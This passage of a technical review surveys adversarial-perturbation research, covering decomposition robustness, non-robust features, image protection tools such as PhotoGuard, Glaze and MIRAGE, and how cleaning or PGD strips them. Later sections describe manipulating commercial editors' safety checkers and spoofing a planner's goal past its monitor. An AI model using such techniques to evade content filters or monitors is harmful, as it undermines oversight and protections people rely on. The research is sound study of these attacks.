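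The original model's loss on new text was 2.71. It was 2.84 with random masks and 2.94 with only the parts of non-zero importance. These differences are larger than they look, since the original model had reached 2.84 after about 27% of its training and 2.94 after about 12%.

The adversarial results depend heavily on the length of the search. These figures come from a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

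| PGD steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67, and a model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The 160-step search therefore makes the output much worse than uniform guessing, although it changes only parts that the decomposition marks as unimportant. Adversarial training was meant to prevent this failure, but it has only made the failure harder to find.

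An evaluator who stopped at 20 steps would report that the decomposition is fairly robust. The divergence was still rising after 320 steps, unlike the loss in most attacks on images, so even the last figure is a lower bound on the worst case.

### Is complete robustness the right goal?

Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition and think one is achievable, but they argue against demanding complete robustness, mainly because of noise. Networks can hold more circuits than they have neurons, and the circuits that are inactive on a given input still add small random amounts to the output. These amounts normally mostly cancel, but an adversary can remove the negative ones and keep the positive ones, producing a large change from circuits that the model was not really using.

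Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add 0.01 or −0.01 to some output, with random signs. Their sum is typically about 1 in either direction, but an adversary that keeps only the positive ones gets about 50. A decomposition of such a network could pass the test only by labeling most of the inactive parts important, which would defeat the purpose of the decomposition.

But this argument applies to an adversary that can fit its mask to one input, whereas in the evaluation one mask has to work on all 128 texts. If the signs vary independently between texts, the shared mask can only favour parts that happen to be positive more often than negative, and the average push in the same example falls from 50 to about 3.5. That is still more than the ordinary noise, so noise may explain some of the divergence. It is a much weaker explanation for a divergence of 40 on a whole batch, especially as the researchers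 share the mask precisely to make the search rely on systematic flaws. A direct test would be to apply the mask from one batch to new texts. If the divergence stayed high, noise in the first batch could not be the cause.

Their second reason is practical. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter for biology, and would be very unlikely to choose one of the rare combinations that ruin the output on other subjects. The modest loss under random masks supports this for people who choose parts by their meaning. Some early evidence that such choices work comes from *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project on the same 67-million-parameter model. It reports that fine-tuning through selected parts went better after its author narrowed the selection to the one part whose description mentioned only German.

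The practical argument is weaker when an optimiser makes the choice, because gradient descent on a set of masks can find rare combinations that a person would never try. In line with this, *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the post that announced the work, reports that adversarial removal seemed important for identifying which parts mattered on particular prompts. It adds that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding such subnetworks, which use random removals or remove as much as they can.

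The search can also make the test stricter than it needs to be. If two rank-one parts belong to a single mechanism, there is no reason to remove one without the other, but the search can still do so. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear how much this matters.

How robust the decomposition must be depends on how people want to use the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of single texts into an explanation of the whole model. For this to work, adding the parts that matter on one text to those that matter on another must not disturb the output on either. They suggest concentrating the search on these combinations, which make up a much smaller set of masks than the full box. A failure there would count directly against the decomposition, whereas a failure elsewhere in the full box may involve a combination that nobody would use.

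## What the perturbations show about a model's features

Sabour and colleagues moved representations a long way with small perturbations even in an untrained network, so the movement alone is not evidence of what a network has learned. Showing that the perturbation contains real information about the classes requires separate evidence, as does showing that the network relies on this information when it classifies ordinary images.

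### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks often succeed by changing patterns that predict the class but that people cannot see. It defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. A useful feature is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker perturbs every input, within the allowed set, to make y × f(x) as low as possible. If the attacker can make the average negative, the feature is useful but non-robust.

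Suppose each input consists of two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After scaling, the average of y × f is 0.71 for the first measurement and 0.89 for the second, so the second is more useful. An attacker who can change each measurement by 0.2 lowers these averages to 0.57 and −0.89, so the second is non-robust.

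The best classifier for these data gives the second measurement 40 times as much weight as the first and is right 98.7% of the time. A classifier that used only the first measurement would be right at most 84.1% of the time. Training only for accuracy therefore favours the second measurement, which is the non-robust feature.

A change of 0.2 is four standard deviations for the second measurement but a fifth of one for the first. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed classes, vulnerability comes from this kind of mismatch between the distance that limits the attacker and the distances that matter in the data.

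### Training sets built by matching representations

To look for such features in real images, Ilyas and colleagues used a network they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random and altered it until its representation in the last layer before the logits was close to that of x. They did this with L2 PGD, taking 1,000 steps of length 0.1 and placing no limit on the total change except that the colours had to stay valid. They then gave the altered image the label of x.

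The random starting image has no connection with that label, so a network can learn to predict the label only from what the search adds. The search adds features that the adversarially trained network represents, but the method must assume that it doesn't change other features. The researchers then trained a new network on the altered images without any attack. They also built a second set of images by matching the representations of an ordinary network.

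| Training images | Training method | Unaltered test images | L2 attack, ε = 0.25 | L2 attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Matched to the adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Matched to an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network in the third row gained considerable robustness without adversarial training, so vulnerability depends partly on what the training images contain. It was still far less robust than the adversarially trained network.

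The images in the fourth row mostly look like their random starting images, so their labels seem wrong to a person, but a network trained on them classified 87.68% of real test images correctly. The results were similar when the new network had a different architecture, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment required small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues chose a random class t for each CIFAR-10 image, ran a targeted attack toward t on an ordinary network, using 100 steps of L2 PGD with ε = 0.5, and labelled the altered image t. To a person, the resulting dataset looks like normal photographs with random labels. A new network trained on it classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

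The attack might have added faint traces of the visible features of class t, and the new network might have learned from those. Gabriel Goh tested this and found that these traces can explain a small part of the accuracy. Another version of the experiment tests this more cleanly by always making t the next class in the list, so every bird gets the label "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would call real birds cats. The new network still classified 43.7% of the test images correctly.

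These features may also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Of five architectures trained on the version with shifted labels, those that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

Preetum Nakkiran, however, constructed perturbations that fool one network but do not transfer to others, and a network trained on them does not learn to classify real images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one set of weights. The experiments with wrong labels show that many perturbations contain class information, but they do not rule out that others are bugs.

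Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes a stricter standard than classification accuracy, under which these features are as useful as natural ones only if a network can learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) questions whether they have to be meaningless to people. A network may respond to a small but highly predictive part of something visible, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, and a slight perturbation may change that response.

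### Inverting a representation

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the same matching search to compare what two kinds of network represent. The search altered one photograph until its representation was close to another photograph's. This is called representation inversion because it tries to recover an image from its representation.

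The result usually still looked like the starting photograph with an ordinary ResNet-50, but it looked like the target with a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3. With the adversarially trained network, the result also looked like the target when the search started from random noise, and when the target belonged to a class the network had never seen.

These searches put effectively no limit on the perturbation's length. With a limit, the researchers could still nearly match the target's representation in the ordinary network while staying close to the starting photograph. In the adversarially trained network, they could not come close to matching it until the limit was far above 3. Even under a tight limit, visible features of the target appeared in the image.

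Engstrom and colleagues conclude that in the adversarially trained network, two images may need similar content to have similar representations. PGD may have missed closer matches, but it still failed to find close ones when allowed changes well beyond the budget used in training, so the network's resistance to very small changes cannot fully explain the failures.

When the search increased a single activation in the adversarially trained network, it added recognisable features to the image, such as stripes or red limbs. In the ordinary network, it increased the activation just as easily, but the images looked meaningless.

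The adversarially trained network had clearer representations but was less accurate on unaltered images. On the full ImageNet dataset, it classified 57.90% of them correctly, compared with 76.13% for the ordinary network. The features that people can recognise therefore belong to a different network and are not a readable version of what the ordinary one has learned.

### Visible patterns from ordinary networks

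*Attack to Explain Deep Representation* disputes the idea that ordinary networks lack visible features. It argues that a perturbation computed for a single image mostly reflects that image's peculiarities. Its method therefore looks for one perturbation that makes a network assign the same target label to many different photographs.

The search uses 256 random photographs, none from the target class, and one fixed "seed" image. Each step combines gradients from the seed and 31 of the photographs, then scales the perturbation down if its L2 length exceeds 10. The search continues until the average probability of the target class reaches 0.8. A second procedure then finds the regions of the perturbation that most strongly activate the network's convolutional layers, multiplies the values there by five and sets the rest to zero. The search resumes, and the second procedure runs again every 50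 steps until step 300.

With four ordinary ImageNet networks, shapes that people can associate with the target class, such as nails or centipedes, gradually appeared in the perturbation. Other networks also assigned these patterns to the target class with high confidence.

To get these patterns, the method no longer requires the perturbation to be invisible. The length limit remains, but it now serves to focus the search on the most influential patterns, which the second procedure then amplifies. The researchers chose the 0.8 threshold by how clear the patterns looked, and most of the evidence is selected pictures.

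The experiment shows that ordinary networks have learned some recognisable features of their classes, but not that a normal attack exploits them. Combining gradients from many photographs tends to cancel whatever is specific to any one of them, and a small perturbation for a single photograph may depend mainly on those specific details.

### Interference between features

The explanation for vulnerability so far has been based on the data. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) look for one in how a network stores its features. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. This causes interference, meaning that activating one feature also changes the readings of others. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps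 the interference small, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that never occur naturally.

Suppose a network should output whichever of four classes has the most evidence, and it stores the evidence in two dimensions. Opposite directions along one axis represent classes 1 and 3, and opposite directions along the other represent classes 2 and 4. If xᵢ is the evidence for class i, the score for class 1 is x₁ − x₃ and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For evidence of (0.6, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), these scores are 0.5 and 0.3, so the network correctly outputs class 1.

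An attacker who can change each value by 0.08 lowers x₁ and x₄ and raises x₂ and x₃, which gives (0.52, 0.48, 0.18, 0.02). Class 1 still has the most evidence, but class 2 now has a higher score, 0.46 compared with 0.34. With four dimensions, the network could store each class separately, and the same attack would fail.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind. In their linear version, the best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to

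wᵢ · (w_k − w_j),

where each w is the direction in which the network stores a class. PGD's perturbations closely matched this formula, with an average cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. The match is less impressive than it looks, because in a linear network the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores.

When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any budget tested. Attacks transferred between networks more often when the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way. The transfer rate was 5% when the inputs were independent, 33% when they were correlated in pairs, and 98% when correlations across all the classes fixed the arrangement.

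The researchers then tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer inserted before the logits. For each successful attack, they measured how the perturbation changed the logits of classes other than the source and target, and compared these changes with those the formula predicts from the last layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, 0.59 with five, and 0.16 with ten, one for each class.

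In transformers trained without a narrow layer, increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions that the representations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations describe an attack's side effects and don't measure how much of the vulnerability comes from interference. Attacks still succeeded on the networks with low correlations, so interference between the class directions in the last layer cannot fully explain the vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

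According to Ilyas and colleagues, whether a feature is robust depends on the data and the allowed perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on the network, because the same feature can be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it interferes with other features. The two explanations are compatible, and both can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data may learn the same fragile patterns or arrange their features in similar ways.

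### Effects on people and monkeys

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested whether the directions found by an attack affect people as well as networks. The study altered photographs using L2 PGD on four ResNet-50 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained. People recruited online saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine animal categories.

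Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers, but those from a network trained at a budget of 3 had a large effect. At a perturbation length of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer matched the original category. When the search aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in photographs of the target category, within the same limit, had no effect.

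The search did not need a class label. One variant moved the representation towards the average representation of 60 photographs of a new category. People still tended to report the intended category, though less often on average.

A perturbation of length 30 is large by the standards of earlier sections. It is about two and a half times as long as the longest perturbation in the usual 8/255 box, and if spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values, it changes each by about 20/255. Gaziv and colleagues chose this length because random perturbations of that length do not change what people see, and because typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart.

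The result could be described as a hidden weakness of human vision or as very efficient image editing, since a picture that most people now see as a dog arguably shows a dog. Either way, people and the network associate some of the same directions with dogs. The match is incomplete, since people needed perturbations about twice as large as a similar network did.

*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to the brain. The researchers recorded activity at about ten sites in a macaque's high-level visual area, fitted a network to the recordings overnight, and used it to design nearly imperceptible changes to new images. The next day, they showed the monkey the original and altered images. In tests with three monkeys, the altered images typically shifted activity in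 the chosen direction by 2.7 standard deviations of its normal variation, about two and a half times the size of the side effects. The network correctly predicted which directions would be easier to move along, but overestimated how far the activity would move.

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) show that this agreement is far from complete. They took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the classifiers confidently choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes.

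Each classifier agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of its own pictures, while the majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average for the four classifiers had to be 50%, because two classifiers disagreed on each picture and a person could agree with only one of them. Individual classifiers could still have scored differently, but none stood out as closer to people.

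A comparison with 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to create the pictures, avoids this problem. These classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

Reznik and colleagues see no conflict with the earlier experiments. Adversarial training constrains a classifier only near the training photographs, and the pictures in their study were not limited to that area. Changing a picture in some directions can move both people and a classifier towards answering "dog", even if they draw the boundary between dogs and other animals in different places.

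### Does the network use what the attack finds?

An attack can work mostly through a direction that the network never uses on ordinary images. Suppose a classifier's score is x₁ + 5x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every ordinary image. The weight of 5 has no effect on ordinary predictions, so training leaves it at its random initial value unless it penalises large weights. But an attacker limited to a perturbation of 0.2 can raise the score by 1 through x₂ and by only 0.2 through x₁.

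Two tests can detect this. One is to try the attack on a second network trained on the same images. That network would start with a different random weight for x₂, so the attack would often fail to transfer. The other is to train a new network on the altered, relabelled images. It would learn nothing useful from them, because the pattern never occurs in real test images.

Ordinary networks have many sensitive directions of their own. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, studied models that use a network's activations to predict responses in human brain scans. The models were about equally accurate on ordinary images, but imperceptible perturbations could change their predictions drastically. Perturbations computed in one step on one ordinary model often had little effect on the others, while those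 from adversarially trained models generalised better. Models with similar accuracy can therefore be sensitive to different directions, and we may learn little about the task or the brain from a direction found in one model.

The norm, budget and training method also affect what a search finds. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 1 affected people less than those from a network trained at 3. Perturbations from a network trained at 10 were also less effective for their size. Networks trained with an L-infinity limit were much weaker at steering people towards a chosen category than those trained with an L2 limit.

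Ilyas and colleagues show mathematically that, for normally distributed classes, training against an L2 attacker gives a classifier that measures distance with a blend of the data's own metric and the L2 norm. Some of what makes an adversarially trained network's features recognisable may therefore come from the limit its developers set on the attack. A recognisable pattern found by attacking such a network is evidence about that network, but not about an ordinary one trained on the same data.

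The experiment with shifted labels is still the best reply to these doubts. If attacks found only unused directions, a network trained on the altered images could not have classified 43.7% of real images correctly, especially as the visible content of its training images pointed to the wrong classes. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so the attacked network very probably uses some of these patterns too.

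This reply works for a whole training set of perturbations, but we can't use it to work out which part of any one perturbation matters. To show that a network uses a particular pattern, a researcher would have to remove that pattern from ordinary images and check whether the predictions change.

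## Protecting images and misleading systems that are not classifiers

Others can use published photographs and artworks to edit a person into a compromising scene, train an image generator to copy an artist's style, or work out where a family took a holiday picture. Most systems that do these things begin with an encoder, so an image's owner can try to change its representation without visibly changing the image. The owner uses the same search as before, but runs it on one network in the hope of misleading another.

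### How image protection works

The owner, or a tool working for the owner, goes through four steps:

1. Choose a surrogate, which is an encoder with public weights that probably resembles the one the other party will use.
2. Choose where the representation should go. This can be the representation of a decoy image, or simply as far as possible from the original.
3. Search for a perturbation that moves the representation there, keeping every colour value within ε of the original.
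4. Publish the altered picture and keep the original private.

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, did this with a tool called PhotoGuard. It targets latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. In these models, an encoder E compresses the picture into a smaller array of numbers, a second network edits the array in many small steps guided by a text prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into a picture. PhotoGuard makes the encoder treat the picture as plain grey:

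minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(grey image)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ 16/255 for every coordinate i.

The first version uses PGD with 200 steps of size 2/255. It leaves the editing model little information about the original image, but the model still follows the prompt. When Salman and colleagues asked the model to place two men from a tennis match at a wedding, it still drew two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws. A second version also runs PGD through the editing steps to make the final output grey, and in this example the suits disappeared. The gradients for the whole editing process did not fit in the memory of a 40 GB graphics processor, so PGD used only a few of the editing steps.

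The researchers measured the effect by comparing edits of protected pictures with edits of the originals, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. Over 60 edits, the score averaged 0.75 when they added only random noise, 0.58 with the encoder version and 0.50 with the version that needs more computation.

*Glaze* (2023), by Shan and colleagues, protects artists against people who fine-tune an image generator on their work. It generates a copy of the artwork in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, then searches for a perturbation that brings the original's representation close to the copy's. The two pictures show the same things, so their representations differ mostly in style. Moving the whole representation would waste much of the allowed change on objects and shapes, which don't need protection.

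Glaze uses 500 steps of Adam rather than PGD in an L-infinity box. It penalises changes above a limit on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people. In its user study, artists rated the protection successful more than 93% of the time, compared with under 5% for unprotected art on Stable Diffusion. The success rate stayed above 90% when the artist's encoder differed from the mimic's in both design and training data.

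### Hiding where someone took a photograph

Niccoli, Becattini and Seidenari (2026), in *Defending from GeoLocalization through Adversarial Road Trips*, apply the idea to location. Their surrogate is GeoCLIP, which compares a photograph's representation with stored representations of coordinates around the world and returns the best match. The search picks a false location at least 2,500 km away and alters the photograph to lower the cross-entropy loss for that location, computed over all the stored locations. The researchers point out that this kind of retrieval is formally a linear classifier in which each location is a class and its stored vector serves as that class's weights.

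These are the results at a budget of 2/255 on about 3,000 photographs, with full access to GeoCLIP.

| Attack | Still located within 2,500 km of the truth | Located within 1 km of the false place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.82% | – |
| FGSM | 55.39% | 0.33% |
| PGD | 8.34% | 71.81% |
| RoadTrip | 1.03% | 93.43% |

FGSM can make the predicted location wrong, but it almost never moves the prediction to the chosen false location, the target. The researchers' own method, RoadTrip, runs PGD towards intermediate locations. It picks five random locations near the target, takes five PGD steps towards each, and keeps the four perturbations whose predicted locations are closest to the target. It then repeats the process from each of those four, picking locations from a smaller area as the predictions get closer.

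A round can require 100 gradients, so some of the improvement over PGD may come from extra computation. But running PGD five times in parallel raised its second figure only to 72.07%. Sending PGD through fixed points on the way to the false location lowered that figure to 32.13%, so choosing good intermediate points seems to matter.

The owner of a photograph does not know which system a stranger will use, so the results on other systems matter more. The next table shows how often two of them, Img2Loc and G3, still placed a photograph within 2,500 km of its true location. GeoShield, an earlier protection, has no chosen destination.

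| Budget | Img2Loc, RoadTrip | Img2Loc, GeoShield | G3, RoadTrip | G3, GeoShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 27.86% | 63.43% | 19.12% | 78.14% |
| 4/255 | 24.52% | 55.52% | 15.42% | 68.67% |
| 8/255 | 23.69% | 44.24% | 16.15% | 54.99% |
| 16/255 | 21.19% | 32.10% | 16.08% | 45.01% |

RoadTrip transfers well and achieves most of its effect at a budget of 2/255, where the change is hardest to see. At that budget, Img2Loc still placed 7.61% of the photographs within 25 km, and G3 placed 3.04%. Both systems retrieve similar examples before a language model reasons about the location, so they share an important step with GeoCLIP. A system without that step might be harder to mislead. Niccoli and colleagues leave tests of compression and other ways to remove the perturbation to future work, though such methods have defeated many earlier protections.

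### The protector moves first

Once a protected picture is online, its owner can no longer change it. Someone trying to defeat the protection can then try different combinations of encoder, training script and cleaning method, and keep the best result. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that the owner's disadvantage is inherent and that better perturbations will not remove it.

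They tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of ten artists. Their most effective cleaning method adds random noise to the protected artwork and then runs it through Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a model that enlarges images. The upscaler was trained on noisy images, so it removes both the added noise and much of the protection.

The team then fine-tuned one generator on the cleaned artworks and another on unprotected originals, and asked crowd workers which generator's pictures were better. If workers preferred the first generator's pictures 50% of the time, the protection would no longer have any effect. For each of the three tools, the median across artists was above 40%.

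Glaze lost much of its effect even without cleaning. When an ordinary fine-tuning script replaced the one Glaze's developers had used, workers preferred the pictures based on protected art 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's own results implied a rate of at most 10%.

Shan and colleagues had also tested noise and compression, and still found a protection rate above 85%. But they applied the denoiser and the upscaler to the mimic's finished pictures, whereas Hönig and colleagues cleaned the artworks before training on them. The studies also used different judges. Hönig's were mainly non-artists, because most artists the team approached were reluctant to take part. That weakens the comparison with Glaze's figures, although many art buyers are not artists either.

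PhotoGuard's protection is easier to remove. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (2023) reports that saving a protected image as a JPEG at 85% to 95% quality already weakens the perturbation enough to allow stable edits.

By 2026, removing the protection no longer required a special method. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image editors with prompts such as "Denoise the image". This worked against six protection schemes, including some watermarks. When they cleaned artworks protected with Mist this way, a classifier placed the intended style among its top three guesses for 74.6% of the imitations, compared with 48.2% for INSIGHT, a method developed specifically to remove such protection.

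Pleimling and colleagues also tried to build protections that would survive cleaning. For UnGANable, which protects photographs of faces, they included the cleaning step in the search for a perturbation. They tested this on 17 pictures whose original protection had been removed by cleaning, and the new protection survived in only 17% of them. The search stalled after about four iterations, so a better search might find more durable perturbations. A similar attempt with another scheme, SIREN, failed completely.

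### The defenders' reply

Salman and colleagues wanted to make malicious editing harder, not impossible, and they acknowledged in 2023 that cropping, filters and future models could defeat PhotoGuard. They proposed that the companies that develop image editors offer the protection themselves and train each new model to respond to the old perturbations. Images protected today would then still be protected against later models, but only models whose developers cooperate.

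Glaze's developers responded to the study by Hönig and colleagues with version 2.1, which targets the cleaning methods in that study. Artists can use it for new work, but it adds no protection to pictures already posted online with an older version.

The strongest recent reply, *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), changes which part of the system the protection targets. The researchers first confirmed that the older approach transfers badly. They computed PhotoGuard perturbations on an open image editor and sent the pictures to commercial editors from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The edit failed for only 2.0% to 12.8% of the pictures, depending on the editor and the version of PhotoGuard.

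The commercial editors differ in design, but all check pictures for prohibited content and refuse to edit those that fail. MIRAGE therefore alters an innocent picture so that the checker flags it. It uses PGD to raise the average similarity between the picture's representation and those of five sexually explicit images and three captions, across eight public models at once. Most of these models are similar to CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. Each step also applies a random change, such as a crop, blur or JPEG compression, so that the perturbation still works after such changes. The search takes 5,000 steps, or about 15 minutes per picture on one graphics processor.

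At a budget of 16/255, OpenAI's editor refused to edit 100% of the protected pictures, Google's 88.5% and xAI's 94.0%. Smaller budgets were less reliable. In a test with 48 pictures of people, the refusal rates were 75% to 90% at 8/255, 17% to 50% at 4/255 and at most 7% at 2/255. The researchers acknowledge that the larger budgets leave visible traces.

They also used Square Attack, the black-box attack in AutoAttack, against OpenAI's public moderation service. The editor refused the resulting images in at most 4.1% of cases, so a perturbation that works on the public service often fails on the editor's internal checker.

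The next table shows what happened when someone tried to remove MIRAGE's protection from the same 48 pictures, at a budget of 16/255.

| Treatment before editing | Refused by GPT-Image | Refused by Gemini | Refused by Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| JPEG at 50% quality | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Square crop, with contrast and sharpening | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
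| Denoising with an open image editor | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| PGD away from the prohibited content | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

The protection survives simple processing far better than PhotoGuard does, and it partly withstands the kind of denoising that Pleimling and colleagues used. But anyone who can run PGD on four public encoders can remove most of it, although this damages the picture somewhat. People can also avoid the checker by editing the picture on their own computer.

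Nasery and colleagues argue that the defender has an advantage because companies would rather refuse a harmless edit than produce a harmful image. That advantage depends on checkers the companies can change at any time, and the results for Grok varied considerably within June 2026. A social network's own filters might also block the owner's protected picture if it looks sexually explicit to a checker.

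These results support Hönig and colleagues' main conclusion. Protection can stop casual misuse by people who upload a picture to a popular service without trying to remove the perturbation. An artist or a person at risk should not publish an image on the assumption that protection will stop someone determined to misuse it.

### A planner with a false goal

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) used the same search to attack LeWorldModel, which plans actions from images. Its encoder turns the current camera image and a picture of the goal into two vectors of 192 numbers each. A second network predicts how the first vector would change under different sequences of actions. The planner chooses the sequence whose predicted final vector is closest to the goal's.

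In the main task, an agent has to push a T-shaped block to the position shown in the goal picture. The attacker renders the same scene with the block somewhere else, and then alters the real goal picture o so that its representation matches that of the false scene:

minimise ‖E(o + δ) − E(false scene)‖², subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i.

The search takes 100 sign steps of ε/10 from a random start, then 20 small steps that keep every colour value a whole number. It runs in about half a second per picture on one graphics processor, and a search with about a fifth as many steps is nearly as effective.

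A perturbation of 4/255 reduced success from 87% to 32%, while random noise of twice that size had no effect. Giving the planner the false scene itself reduced success to 18%, so the perturbation caused most of the drop that a completely false goal would cause. The system has a monitor that compares its predictions with later observations, but the goal picture is not among those predictions, so the monitor cannot detect the change. The attacker needs the encoder's weights, and whether the attack transfers to other encoders remains an open question.

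Targets need to be chosen carefully. In a task with a robot arm, the researchers' renderer drew the floor pattern slightly out of place. This error moved the representation further than a real 23-degree movement of the arm did, and using such an image as the goal roughly halved the planner's success even without an attack. The researchers took their targets for this task from real recordings so that they would not blame the attack for failures caused by the misplaced floor.

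### Does removing the label change the purpose?

The attack on the planner uses no class labels, but it still aims to make a system fail. Like the feature-space attacks on classifiers, it is unsuccessful if the system still works, even if the representation moves as intended.

This happened in another of the planner's tasks, moving a cube. At 8/255, the search covered 97% of the squared distance to the false goal's representation, but the planner's success rate fell only from 70% to 53%. The search was almost a complete success for studying the encoder, but it mostly failed as sabotage. In 73% of the trials the cube was already close enough to its goal at the start, so the planner often had little left to get wrong.

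By the same standard, image protection counts as an attack, even though its purpose is defensive. PhotoGuard fails if the editor still produces a convincing fake, even when the encoder maps the protected image to the representation of a grey one. MIRAGE is even closer to the original use of PGD, because it moves representations to make a classifier give a wrong answer.
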